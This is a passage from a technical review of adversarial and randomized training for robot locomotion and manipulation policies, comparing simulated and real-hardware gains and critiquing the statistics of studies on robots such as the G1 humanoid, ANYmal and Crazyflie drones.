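Its training used a pool of earlier opponents, as did the training of Tang and colleagues' chasing quadruped. In simulation, this worked better than training only against the latest opponent. The flights included only two to five attempts per pairing, too few to confirm that ranking. They also had no wind, and an opponent that dodges changes the drone's task but doesn't disturb its flight.

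The most direct claim that training against opponents improves transfer comes from drone racing. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) found that policies trained to win races against each other transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone. Both used the same simulator, randomization and hardware. But the policies trained alone were rewarded for progress along the course and the racers for winning, so the difference in reward could also explain the result.

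## How much robustness reached the real robot, and was the adversary the cause?

Adversarially trained policies beat their comparison policies both in simulation and in reality on at least three robots: the KUKA arm that pulled tangled plastic apart, the ANYmal quadruped and the G1 humanoid. It is harder to judge how much of the simulated gain carried over, because most studies ran different tests in simulation and on the real robot, and some had no comparison policy on the real robot.

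The table covers studies that trained an adversary and then ran the resulting policy on hardware. Each gain is the change from the comparison policy to the adversarially trained one. The table omits ALMI because the version tested on the real humanoid was trained without a learned attacker.

| Study and robot | Where the adversary acted in training | Gain in simulation | Comparison policy on hardware | Gain on hardware | Disturbance in the hardware test |
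|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues, Baxter arm | On the real robot, shaking and snatching objects | No simulation | Trained on more ordinary grasps | Lifts: 47% to 65% (weak grip), 68% to 82% (strong grip) | None |
| Laux and colleagues, KUKA arm | Simulated starting positions | 17% to 40% on new starts | No adversary | 10% to 42% on new starts | None beyond the new starts |
| Jian and colleagues, D'Claw hand | Simulated joint commands | About 30% to 50%, on a different task | No adversary | 38% to 92% under the strongest random noise | Noise and attacks added in software |
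| Gu and colleagues, pendulum | In simulation, then through a second motor on the rig | – | No adversary | Higher reward, shown as plots | Added weights, motor torque |
| Kobayashi, Stella quadruped | On the real robot, through false leg forces | Best score on a worm-like robot, with overlapping ranges | None | Unknown | Virtual forces, pulls by hand |
| Long and colleagues, Aliengo and A1 | Simulated forces on the body | Followed commands better than after random pushes | None | Unknown | Kicks and pulls of unknown force |
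| Wang and colleagues, Go2 | Simulated tugs | – | Trained against another learned adversary | Stood above 120 N; the other fell under a weaker pull | Measured tugs |
| Shi and colleagues, ANYmal | Simulated commands, tilt readings and forces | Harder to topple than after random pushes | The same policy before retraining | Lost balance at 3° of false tilt; withstood 5° | False signals, disturbance by an operator |
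| Zhang and colleagues, G1 humanoid | Simulated sensor and motor errors | 94% to 97% under random errors, 0% to 96% under attack | Trained with random errors | 65% to 90% of crossings | Rough terrain only |
| Zhai and colleagues, quadrotor | Simulated disturbances | Less overshoot in pitch and roll | Conventional PID controller | Error 39% lower in pitch, 63% lower in roll, 40% higher in yaw | Loads, in separate flights |

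The D'Claw has one of the largest hardware gains, but the experimenters injected noise into its joint commands, the same channel the adversary had used in training. The result shows that the protection carried over to a real hand. It is weaker evidence of protection against faults that arise on their own.

### Setting simulated gains beside real ones

Laux and colleagues ran the same test in simulation and on the real arm. Training against the adversary gave an advantage on new starting positions of about 23 points in simulation and 32 on the real arm, so the gain seems to have transferred in full, though the results are too scattered to be sure. The ANYmal team also ran a matched test, in which the same attack toppled both the simulated and the real robot with tilt errors of 3 degrees, but neither with errors of 2 degrees.

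The G1 figures are harder to compare. Under the simulated attack, the policy trained with random errors succeeded 0% of the time and the adversarially trained one 96%. On real terrain, the two succeeded in about 65% and 90% of crossings. The real gain was about a quarter of the simulated one, but that ratio means very little because the two tests expose the policies to different kinds of error. In the simulated attack, an opponent that can read the robot's full state picks the most damaging errors it can find. Gravel and stairs may also cause large errors, but these come at the worst moment only by chance.

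Zhang and colleagues' other simulated test, with random errors, has the opposite problem. There the gain was only three points, from 94.4% to 97.4%, much less than on the real robot. Counting failures makes the comparison easier:

- Under random errors, failures fell from 5.6 to 2.6 in 100.
- On real terrain, they fell from about 35 to 10.
- Under the learned attack, they fell from 100 to about 4.

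The real course was harder than the simulated test with random errors and easier than the simulated attack. Suppose each crossing either contains only errors like the random ones or includes one moment as bad as the attack, which always makes the randomized policy fall. That policy's 65% success rate on the real course would mean that about 31% of crossings included such a moment. The adversarially trained policy should then have succeeded in about 97% of crossings, but it succeeded in 90%. This model is crude, partly because the simulated rates also include the motion-copying task, but it suggests that the real course contained difficulties that neither simulated test covered, and that adversarial training helped less with those.

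The difference between the policies in undisturbed simulation was a poor guide to the difference on real robots. In their 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each simulated walking policy strayed from its commanded speed without disturbances. The error was 0.206 metres per second for the randomized policy and 0.195 for the adversarially trained one, about 5% lower. On real terrain, the two methods were 26 points apart. In the conference version, the simulated difference grew to about 24%, but the hardware gap barely changed, at 25 points.

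### Why simulated toughness might not transfer

RARL relies on the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) extends this idea to a robot's joints, treating everything the simulator gets wrong as an extra torque that depends on the robot's state. Domain randomization can produce only the torques that the simulator's formulas allow. For example, if the formulas have no term for a springy joint, varying mass or friction won't add one.

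A learned adversary is limited in the same way by its perturbation space. The Aliengo's disturber pushed at the centre of mass, so it could imitate a wrong body weight quite well but not a knee whose gears stick in one position. A policy can therefore be very hard to beat within its adversary's limits and still fail on an error outside them.

**Delays.** A real motor receives its command a little late. During that delay the robot applies an old torque, and the error is roughly the delay multiplied by how fast the commanded torque is changing:

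$$\Delta\tau \approx \delta\,\dot\tau$$

If a policy changes a joint's torque by 2,000 newton-metres per second and the command arrives 10 milliseconds late, the torque is wrong by 20 newton-metres. The error grows with how fast the policy changes torque, while an adversary's force limit stays fixed. This could work against adversarial training, which tends to reward fast, forceful recoveries. The retrained ANYmal reacted more strongly than the original and still stayed up, so the effect doesn't necessarily make a robot fall.

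A policy trained against strong pushes may rely on torque or thrust that the real motors can't supply. In a study of which training choices let drone policies work in real flight, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this kind of mismatch matters. They trained policies with one simulator setting at a time wrong by 30%, then flew a figure of eight on a real Crazyflie drone. The drone strayed from its path by an average of 2.8 centimetres with every setting calibrated and 10.7 centimetres with the thrust setting wrong. With the mass wrong, it couldn't fly the course.

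They then randomized each wrong setting by 30% in training. This worked for the policy with the wrong thrust, whose error fell to 3.5 centimetres. The policy with the wrong mass still failed, even though the drone's true mass lay inside the randomized range, near its lower end. Including the real value in training is evidently not enough if most training happens far from it. A policy that trains mostly against extreme attacks could fail for the same reason.

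Simulators model the ground as stiffer and simpler than it is, and some don't let engineers change its softness during training. An adversary that pushes on the robot's body may never make a foot sink slowly into a mat. Forces on the feet come closer to this effect, which may be why the ANYmal team included them.

An adversary is rewarded for any failure, including one that can happen only in simulation. Training against such a failure wastes effort and may make the policy needlessly cautious. The ANYmal attack did work on the real robot, and the distorted object shapes that Goel and colleagues found in simulation also defeated a real arm. But both attacks are easy to copy exactly, since one consists of numbers in software and the other of solid objects. The ANYmal team left simulated forces out of its hardware test because it couldn't reproduce them accurately, so it is much less certain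 that weaknesses found by a pushing adversary are real.

The protagonist can exploit the simulator too. A simulated drone may survive a jump from full thrust to none between consecutive control steps, but a real drone can't make that jump. Chen and colleagues tried seven ways of discouraging such jumps, and policies trained with four of them failed on the real Crazyflie at one or more of three speeds. A policy's defence against an adversary could depend on equally impossible actions, and simulated tests wouldn't reveal this.

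### Robots trained without a learned opponent

The TOCABI humanoid, which is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms, provides the most useful comparison. At the start of each simulated run, the TOCABI team gave a small neural network random weights, and they never trained it. The network converted the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres at the joints and forces of up to 80 newtons on the base. Because its weights stayed fixed throughout a run, its disturbances were consistent, so a knee that dragged in one posture would drag again when the robot returned to it.

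The team compared this method with domain randomization, which included random pushes, and with the random joint torques of Campanaro and colleagues. It trained several policies with each method and tested them on the real robot. On the laboratory floor, policies from all three methods followed commands about equally well. The team then fitted different feet that added 3 kilograms per leg, attached extra batteries to the base, and had the robot walk over a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. The robot fell with every domain-randomized policy. It crossed the mat with some of the policies trained with random torques, but fell or veered badly with the others. It crossed with all the policies trained with random networks.

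The team's simulated test with physics absent from training predicted this order, but their test that widened the usual randomized settings by 10% did not. In the first test, on soft, rough ground with altered feet, all three domain-randomized policies fell within 6 seconds. Two of the three random-torque policies fell within a minute, and none of the random-network policies did. In the second test, domain randomization succeeded in 89.5% of runs and random torques in 77.9%, the reverse of their order on the mat.

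The experiment included no learned adversary, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better. A learned adversary's disturbances depend on the robot's state and aim to make it fail. The random network's disturbances depend on the state but don't aim at failure, and they still beat random torques on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the G1 changed both features at once, because their baseline drew its errors at random. Some of that 25-point gain might therefore have come from the errors' dependence on the robot's state rather than from an adversary choosing them.

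OpenAI had used a similar method, which it called a random network adversary, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). A network with random weights, redrawn for each simulated run, altered the hand's actions. The real hand could handle the cube even with a rubber glove on or some fingers tied together. But OpenAI also randomized many other things, over ranges that widened automatically as the policy improved, so the hand's success can't be attributed to the network.

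Another approach keeps the random disturbances and changes how the policy learns from them. Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained an Aliengo this way in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*. Their method estimates the distribution of returns that might follow from a state and maximises the average of the worst half, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of all of them.

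Suppose, with invented numbers, that one way of walking earns returns of 100, 90, 80 and 10 in four equally likely situations, and another earns 72, 70, 66 and 60. The averages are 70 and 67, so ordinary training would select the first. The two lowest returns average 45 for the first and 63 for the second, so risk-averse training would select the second. Shi and colleagues also added large penalties for dangerous states, such as a roll of more than 1 radian, to make the bad outcomes stand out. Each penalty applied with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which hardly changes the average return but changes the worst cases.

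In simulation, the risk-averse policy landed safely in 92.7% of attempts to step down from a platform 40 centimetres high, compared with 14.4% for an ordinary policy and 20.6% for one trained with wider randomization. At 45 centimetres its success rate fell to 30.5%, still about twice that of either other policy. In another simulated test, the robot carried a ball that rolled about in a container on flat ground, under 100-newton pushes. The risk-averse robot stayed up for 95% of the test on average, compared with 21% for the ordinary policy, and wider randomization again didn't help.

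Shi and colleagues show pictures and videos of a real Aliengo recovering from pushes and missed steps, but they include no comparison policy. Long and colleagues give the same kind of evidence for their disturber, also on an Aliengo. A viewer could not tell from either set of videos whether the policy had trained against an opponent.

A policy can also look robust because it is cautious. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a single policy with an adjustable level of risk-taking, which the researchers also ran on a real ANYmal. When commanded to walk up a large step, the policy attempts the climb in its risk-seeking setting but avoids a fall in its risk-averse setting by not climbing.

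On small drones, random disturbances have helped less. Javeed and López Jiménez (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor*, trained one policy with random pushes and another without. In evaluation, which appears to have been simulated, the policy trained without pushes did better under horizontal forces, and the two did about equally well under vertical ones. With stronger training pushes, the policy didn't learn at all.

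That test is flawed, though, because the drone's reward depended on its distance from a hovering point, and a horizontal push sometimes carried it there faster, so reward rose with the disturbance. On the real drone, Javeed and López Jiménez created wind by hand and saw the drone return to its hovering point, but they don't describe comparing the two policies in flight. Their conclusion that training with disturbances makes no significant difference is therefore weakly supported. Both policies also passed their commands to a conventional PID controller, which may have absorbed much of the disturbance.

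*GustPilot* shows how much that lower layer can matter. Its learned policy chooses a velocity, and a separate controller turns the velocity into motor commands. The researchers trained policies by the same procedure, with simulated fan jets of random strength. They then flew the policies through gates with either the Crazyflie's standard PID controller or one that measures the drone's acceleration and adjusts the thrust to remove any shortfall, whatever its cause.

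Across four real courses, three of them windy, the version with acceleration feedback scored an average of 94.6%, against 36.0% for the PID version. The score combines flights completed, gates passed and collisions avoided. In the wind from four fixed fans, the PID version never finished the course. The difference of about 59 points came from a change in conventional control engineering, and it is more than twice the 25 points that separated the two G1 policies on real terrain. When a flight study compares a learned policy only with a PID controller, as Zhai and colleagues did, any improvement could come from the adversary or from replacing the controller.

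In Huang's simulated comparison of training winds, simple random gusts did best, and the drone's spare thrust limited its robustness more than the realism of the training wind did. This suggests that a better training adversary would not help a drone that has run out of thrust either.

### What random sampling misses

A learned adversary is most useful for failures that random disturbances almost never produce, and it isn't obvious that any failures from single pushes are that rare. Suppose a robot falls only when a push comes from within a 30-degree arc, has a force in the top fifth of the range and lands during one fifth of the stride. A random push meets these conditions once in 300 tries. If a simulator runs 4,096 robots and pushes each of them every 4 seconds, that happens about three times per simulated second. Training will include such pushes constantly, although they make up only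 a small part of the average it optimises.

Sequences of errors are different. If a fall requires ten independent errors in a row, each in the right tenth of its range, the chance is 1 in 10 billion. The TOCABI policies trained on just under a billion control steps, so their training probably never included such a sequence. An adversary can find one gradually, because it is rewarded for making the robot tilt a little and can build on that. The ANYmal attack used this kind of sequence, built up from small tilt errors and misleading commands over many steps.

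Risk-averse training can't fill this gap, because it only gives more weight to bad runs that random sampling has already produced. A random network comes closer, because one draw of its weights fixes its response to every state in the run, so the ten errors no longer have to arise independently. But nothing biases it toward the harmful sequence over the harmless ones.

In the G1 simulations, the randomized policy coped well with random errors but always failed under attack, so the gap is real there. The hardware results are less clear on whether such rare sequences matter in practice. Adversarial training removed a similar share of the randomized policy's failures on each terrain: 70% on stairs, 78% on slopes, 76% on gravel, 63% on sand and 72% on grass. If the adversary had mainly taught the robot to survive special moments, such as the approach to a staircase, the benefit should be concentrated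 on terrain with many of them. The gain in percentage points was larger on stairs (37) than on grass (13), but the randomized policy also fell far more often on stairs, so there were more falls to prevent.

Such an even reduction looks more like a general improvement in balance than the repair of a few hidden weaknesses. That is just as useful for keeping a robot upright, but methods without an opponent may provide it too. Testing a random-network policy and an adversarially trained one on the same G1 and the same stairs would show whether the opponent's targeting of weaknesses adds anything.

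## How were the results reported, and what can the numbers bear?

Most of these studies report careful statistics for the simulated tests but very few for the hardware tests. In the quadrotor study, Zhai and colleagues trained each method from seven random starts and ran 700 test episodes at each of 100 combinations of body masses, or 70,000 simulated runs per method and body. They flew the real drone past the racing gates three times, once with each load.

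The researchers passed a controller in simulation only if it failed in fewer than 2% of runs, because a single failure can wreck a real robot. Three flights without a crash are too few to show that a drone meets that standard. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For three flights, that chance stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 63%, so three clean flights rule out only failure rates higher than that. By the same 5% threshold, showing that the failure rate is below 2% would take 149 flights without a crash.

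The Aliengo study also reported its simulated results more rigorously than its real-robot results. Long and colleagues repeated every simulated walking test 32 times and drew 95% confidence intervals, but described the real robot's performance through pictures and videos. By the same arithmetic, one clip of a quadruped surviving a kick is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

Running a comparison policy once isn't much better. If two policies each fall in half of their runs, one run of each will show the new policy standing and the old one falling a quarter of the time. The tug test on the Go2 and the G1's dance both appear, from their papers, to be comparisons of this kind.

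### What each hardware test recorded

| Study and robot | Hardware runs | Form of the result | Size of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues, Baxter arm | 100 per network and grip | Successes for each object | No disturbance |
| Laux and colleagues, KUKA arm | 60 per method on new starts | Success rates with standard errors | No disturbance |
| Jian and colleagues, D'Claw hand | 50 per policy and noise level | Success rates | Set in software |
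| Gu and colleagues, pendulum | Not given | Plots | Known weights, motor torque |
| Kobayashi, Stella quadruped | Not given | Behaviour at three stages of training | Virtual forces set, hand pulls unmeasured |
| Long and colleagues, Aliengo and A1 | Not given | Pictures and videos | Unmeasured |
| Wang and colleagues, Go2 | One plotted per policy | Force over time | Measured |
| Shi and colleagues, ANYmal | Not given | Kept or lost its balance | Tilt errors set, operator's pushes unmeasured |
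| Zhang and colleagues, G1 humanoid | Five groups of ten per terrain, one dance | Success rates with a spread, joint errors | No added disturbance |
| Zhai and colleagues, quadrotor | One flight per load, no count for the error comparison | Flight paths, average errors | Known loads |

Zhai and colleagues do test significance on the physical quadrotor, marking the tracking errors that pass a t-test at the 1% level, but they don't specify in the main text what they counted as one observation. If it was each sensor reading, a minute of flight at 100 readings a second would give 6,000 observations, with neighbouring readings almost identical because a drone can't change its rotation much in a hundredth of a second. A t-test assumes independent observations, so nearly any difference would come out as significant, including one caused by a gust during a single flight.

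Researchers also choose which runs a reader sees. Long and colleagues refer readers to supplementary material for all their real-world videos, but don't say how many attempts they made. None of the Baxter, Aliengo, G1 and quadrotor papers reports randomizing the order of trials or keeping the operator from knowing which policy was running. These precautions matter most when a person kicks the robot and less when the robot climbs stairs, although someone still has to place it at the bottom step.

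The failures shown in papers are mostly those of the comparison policy. The randomized G1 policy trips on the ridges between terrains and falls during the dance, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe how the adversarially trained policy failed in about one in ten crossings. Those failures would show what the learned attacker had missed. Three studies also report problems with their own methods. The Baxter results include the hand tool that the adversarially trained networks handled worse than the baseline did, Jian and colleagues report the noise level at which their own policy collapsed, and Kobayashi reports that his robot fell more often after longer training.

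### Intervals for the counted trials

Where a paper gives success counts, a reader can work out the uncertainty. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured over *n*₁ and *n*₂ trials, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference. On the Baxter at full force, the snatch-trained network lifted 82 objects out of 100 and the baseline 68. The standard error is √(0.00148 + 0.00218), or 6 points, so the 14-point gain has an interval of roughly 2 to 26 points.

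| Comparison on hardware | Difference in points | 95% interval from trial counts |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter, strong grip: snatch-trained against no adversary | 14 | 2 to 26 |
| Baxter, strong grip: snatch-trained against shake-trained | 2 | −9 to 13 |
| Baxter, weak grip: snatch-trained against no adversary | 18 | 4 to 32 |
| Baxter, weak grip: 6,000 shaking attempts against 16,000 ordinary ones | 5 | −9 to 19 |
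| KUKA arm, new starts: adversary against none | 32 | 17 to 46 |
| D'Claw, strongest noise: adversary against none | 54 | 39 to 69 |
| G1, stairs: learned attacker against random errors | 37 | 20 to 54 |
| G1, grass: learned attacker against random errors | 13 | 1 to 25 |

The G1 rows assume 50 trials per policy on each terrain.

The results for shaking and snatching, 80% and 82%, are too close to tell apart. So are the 52% and 47% that Pinto and colleagues use to argue that adversarial data are more useful than extra ordinary data. Their weak-grip results over successive rounds of training were 43%, 52%, 58%, 55% and 65%, each uncertain by about 10 points either way. The general rise is probably real, but the dip when snatching began could easily be noise.

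These intervals are also too narrow if the aim is to predict how the arm would do with other unfamiliar objects. Ten tries at the same water gun aren't ten independent pieces of evidence about objects in general, since a network that grips it well once will tend to grip it well again. The sample is then ten objects, and the natural calculation takes one difference per object. At full force the snatch-trained network's advantage, in lifts out of ten, was

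4, −4, 3, 0, 4, 2, 5, 0, 0, 0.

The mean difference is 1.4 lifts, with a standard error of 0.86. With only ten values, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.26. The interval for the headline comparison, 82% against 68%, then runs from −0.5 to 3.3 lifts, or −5 to 33 percentage points, and now includes zero. With the weak grip, the same calculation gives 4 to 32 points, about the same as before, so the less quoted result of 65% against 47% is more robust.

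### One trained policy or many

Training methods have the same problem, because repeating a method gives a different policy each time. Fifty trials of one policy therefore give a very good estimate of how that policy performs, but a rather poor estimate of how well its training method works.

Laux and colleagues tested five policies per method on the KUKA arm, so their results show how much the uncertainty depends on whether it is calculated from trials or from policies. Treating every trial as independent puts the gain in success rate from adversarial training between 17 and 46 points. But the adversarially trained policies' average success rate of 42% had a standard error of 17 points across the five policies. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, so the rate could lie between zero and about 89%.

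For the G1, where the number of trained policies is unknown, suppose as a guess that success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, around an average of 70%. Fifty trials of a single policy estimate the method's average with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.10^2+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}}\approx 0.12$$

or 12 points. Five trials of each of ten policies take the same robot time and bring it down to 7 points, because the first term shrinks to a tenth of its size. More trials of the one policy would barely help. Even a thousand would leave the error at about 10 points.

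### Two versions of the G1 study

Zhang and colleagues posted the first version of the G1 study on 11 July 2025 and the third on 13 November, under a new title that the conference paper also uses. The two sets of hardware results have different conditions but nearly the same outcomes. Each pair of percentages gives the randomized policy first and the adversarially trained one second.

| | First preprint, July 2025 | Conference paper, 2026 |
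|---|---|---|
| Trials per terrain | 20 | Five groups of ten |
| Slopes | 30 degrees: 55%, 90% | 22 degrees: 54%, 90% |
| Stairs | 45%, 85% | 47%, 84% |
| Gravel | 70%, 90% | 71%, 93% |
| Sand | 70%, 90% | 73%, 90% |
| Grass | 80%, 95% | 82%, 95% |
| Length of dance | 48 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Randomized policy stopped after | 26 seconds | 65 seconds |

With 20 trials per policy, each success rate in the preprint is imprecise. On stairs, the randomized policy succeeded 9 times and the adversarially trained one 17. The exact 95% intervals are 23% to 68% for the randomized policy and 62% to 97% for the other. They are calculated from the binomial distribution because the bell-curve approximation is unreliable for so few trials. The lower end of the randomized policy's interval is the true success rate at which 9 or more successes in 20 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end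 is the rate at which 9 or fewer would.

Those intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the difference is due to chance. If the 26 successes in 40 trials were divided at random between the two policies, a split at least this uneven would occur 1.9% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. An approximate interval for the difference runs from 10 to 62 percentage points. So the adversarially trained policy was probably better on stairs, but the trials by Zhang and colleagues leave the size of its advantage very uncertain. On grass, with 16 successes against 19, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

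The conference paper's larger trial count nominally narrows the uncertainty, but the two sets of results agree surprisingly closely. If the trials were independent and the underlying rates were the same, sampling error alone would make the 20-trial and 50-trial figures differ by 5 to 11 points on a typical terrain. All ten pairs differ by 3 points or less. The slope results also hardly changed, although the slope became 8 degrees gentler, which should help the weaker policy.

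The dance figures agree exactly. Both times, the randomized policy stopped after the same fraction of the dance, since 26/48 and 65/120 both reduce to 13/24. Multiplying the preprint's two times by 2.5 gives the conference paper's. This may be coincidence. It would also happen if both papers describe one recording, with the frames converted to seconds at different rates. (The caption of the conference paper's dance plot also attributes the runs to the walking policies, which looks like a labelling slip.)

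Neither paper explains how its trials relate to the other's. The later success rates may include the earlier trials, or the scoring may have changed. Either way, a reader shouldn't count the later result as a replication of the earlier one.

### Percentages that fifty trials cannot produce

Five of the conference paper's ten success rates (47%, 71%, 73%, 93% and 95%) are odd numbers, but 50 pass-or-fail trials can give only even percentages. All ten of the preprint's rates are multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 trials.

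The reported spreads raise a similar difficulty. Each group of ten can only score a multiple of 10%. If five groups average 90% and aren't all equal, the scores with the least spread are 80, 90, 90, 90 and 100. Their standard deviation is 7.1 points and their standard error is 3.2, or 2.8 using the formula that gives the smallest value. The adversarially trained policy's result on sand is 90% with a spread of 2.0, which is smaller than any of these.

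The extended version's appendix defines the success rate as successes divided by trials, so trials probably did not receive partial credit. A hundred trials per terrain could produce all ten rates. Unequal group sizes could also produce odd percentages, for example if the team discarded trials after a sensor fault. The appendix mentions neither possibility.

The mismatch is small compared with the gaps the study reports, and changing 47% to 46% or 48% wouldn't change which policy did better. But without the raw counts, readers can't check the spreads, and the intervals calculated above for the G1 depend on a number of trials that doesn't fit the results.

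The advertised 40% improvement is relative to the baseline. The average success rate was 90.4%, against 65.4% for the baseline, a gain of 25 points, or 38% in relative terms. Averaging the relative gains on each terrain gives 43%, so 40% is a fair round figure. But the abstract calls it only an improvement in the success rate, so readers could mistake it for a gain of 40 percentage points, which would put the success rate at 105%.

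### Code, settings and trained weights

Other researchers can make up for thin reporting if they can rerun the test. Long and colleagues promise to publish both training and deployment code, and their appendix lists the reward weights, randomisation ranges and pseudocode. The conference paper on the G1 links to an extended version whose appendix gives the network sizes, the training settings and the limits on every attack, such as 5% on joint torques and 2.5 centimetres on the shift in the height map. The appendix also states that a separate laptop turned the robot's laser scans into the height map, which could affect delays.

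Another laboratory can use the training settings to repeat the training, but not to test the same policy, because a new run produces a new network. For checking a hardware claim, the trained weights of both policies are more useful than the code, and they'd take up very little space.

### What guidance on robot evaluation asks for

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) criticise robotics researchers' reliance on success rates in physical experiments. They recommend reporting the experimental conditions explicitly, complementing success rates with other metrics, analysing the results statistically and describing how policies fail. They demonstrate these practices on real robots with several learned manipulation policies.

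By those four recommendations, the G1 study does fairly well on test conditions and on the extra metric of joint error, partly follows the one on statistics, and describes its own policy's failures poorly. Readers can see the conditions of the Aliengo hardware test but cannot reproduce them. The quadrotor study measured the payloads and tracking errors but did not report how many runs the errors came from. Both the Aliengo and quadrotor teams analysed their simulations statistically, so they knew how to do the same for their hardware results.

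Better hardware protocols are within a laboratory's reach, as the counted staircase trips in the ANYmal-D study of safety curricula showed.

### A test that could settle the question

Nobody has run a hardware comparison that isolates the effect of the learned opponent. The G1 is the obvious robot to use, since there is already a G1 result to confirm or overturn.

1. Start from one walking policy and continue training it in three ways: against a learned attacker, with random errors of the same kinds and limits, and with the untrained random networks that worked on TOCABI. Give each method the same number of further updates.
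2. Train ten policies per method and put all thirty on the robot. If researchers deploy only the policy that did best in simulation, they measure their selection as well as the method.
3. Have each policy climb the same stairs 20 times, with a measured blow to the body in half of the trials. A 5-kilogram bag that swings down through 20 centimetres on a rope arrives at about 2 metres per second, and does so every time.
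4. Let software choose the policy for each trial at random and hide its name from the operator. Record every attempt, score it from video and publish the whole list, including aborted trials.
5. Measure how well the robot follows its speed command, so that a policy can't score by standing still.
6. Train new attackers against each finished policy and run them in the real robot's software, with a harness to catch it.

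The stair trials add up to 600 climbs, or 20 hours on the robot at two minutes each. That is modest beside the 40,000 grasp attempts that the Baxter's network trained on before it faced an adversary. If policies from the same method vary by 10 points, as guessed earlier, the difference between two methods would have a margin of about 13 points either way. The trials could then confirm or refute a gap of 25 points, but separating the learned attacker from the random network would take about 25 policies per method if the two differ by only 10 points.

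Researchers could save time by stopping early, but they need a rule that accounts for repeated testing. Applying an ordinary 5% test five times as the data accumulate, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping rule in advance.

In one simple sequential test, a policy from each method climbs the stairs in turn, and the researchers discard every pair of trials in which both succeed or both fall. They then compare the hypothesis that the methods are equal, with each winning half of the remaining pairs, against the hypothesis that the adversarially trained policy wins 80% of them. A running score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 whenever the adversarially trained policy wins and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 whenever it loses. Testing stops in favour of the adversarially trained policy when the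 score reaches 18, and in favour of no difference when it falls to about 0.1. These limits keep the chance of finding an advantage when there is none near 5%, and the chance of missing an 80% win rate near 10%.

Seven straight wins would be enough to stop, since 1.6⁷ is about 27. With the success rates reported for the G1, the adversarially trained policy should win about 83% of the pairs with different outcomes, and the test would usually finish after 30 to 35 pairs. Each pair should use newly trained policies, because repeated trials of the same two networks would only show which of those two is better.
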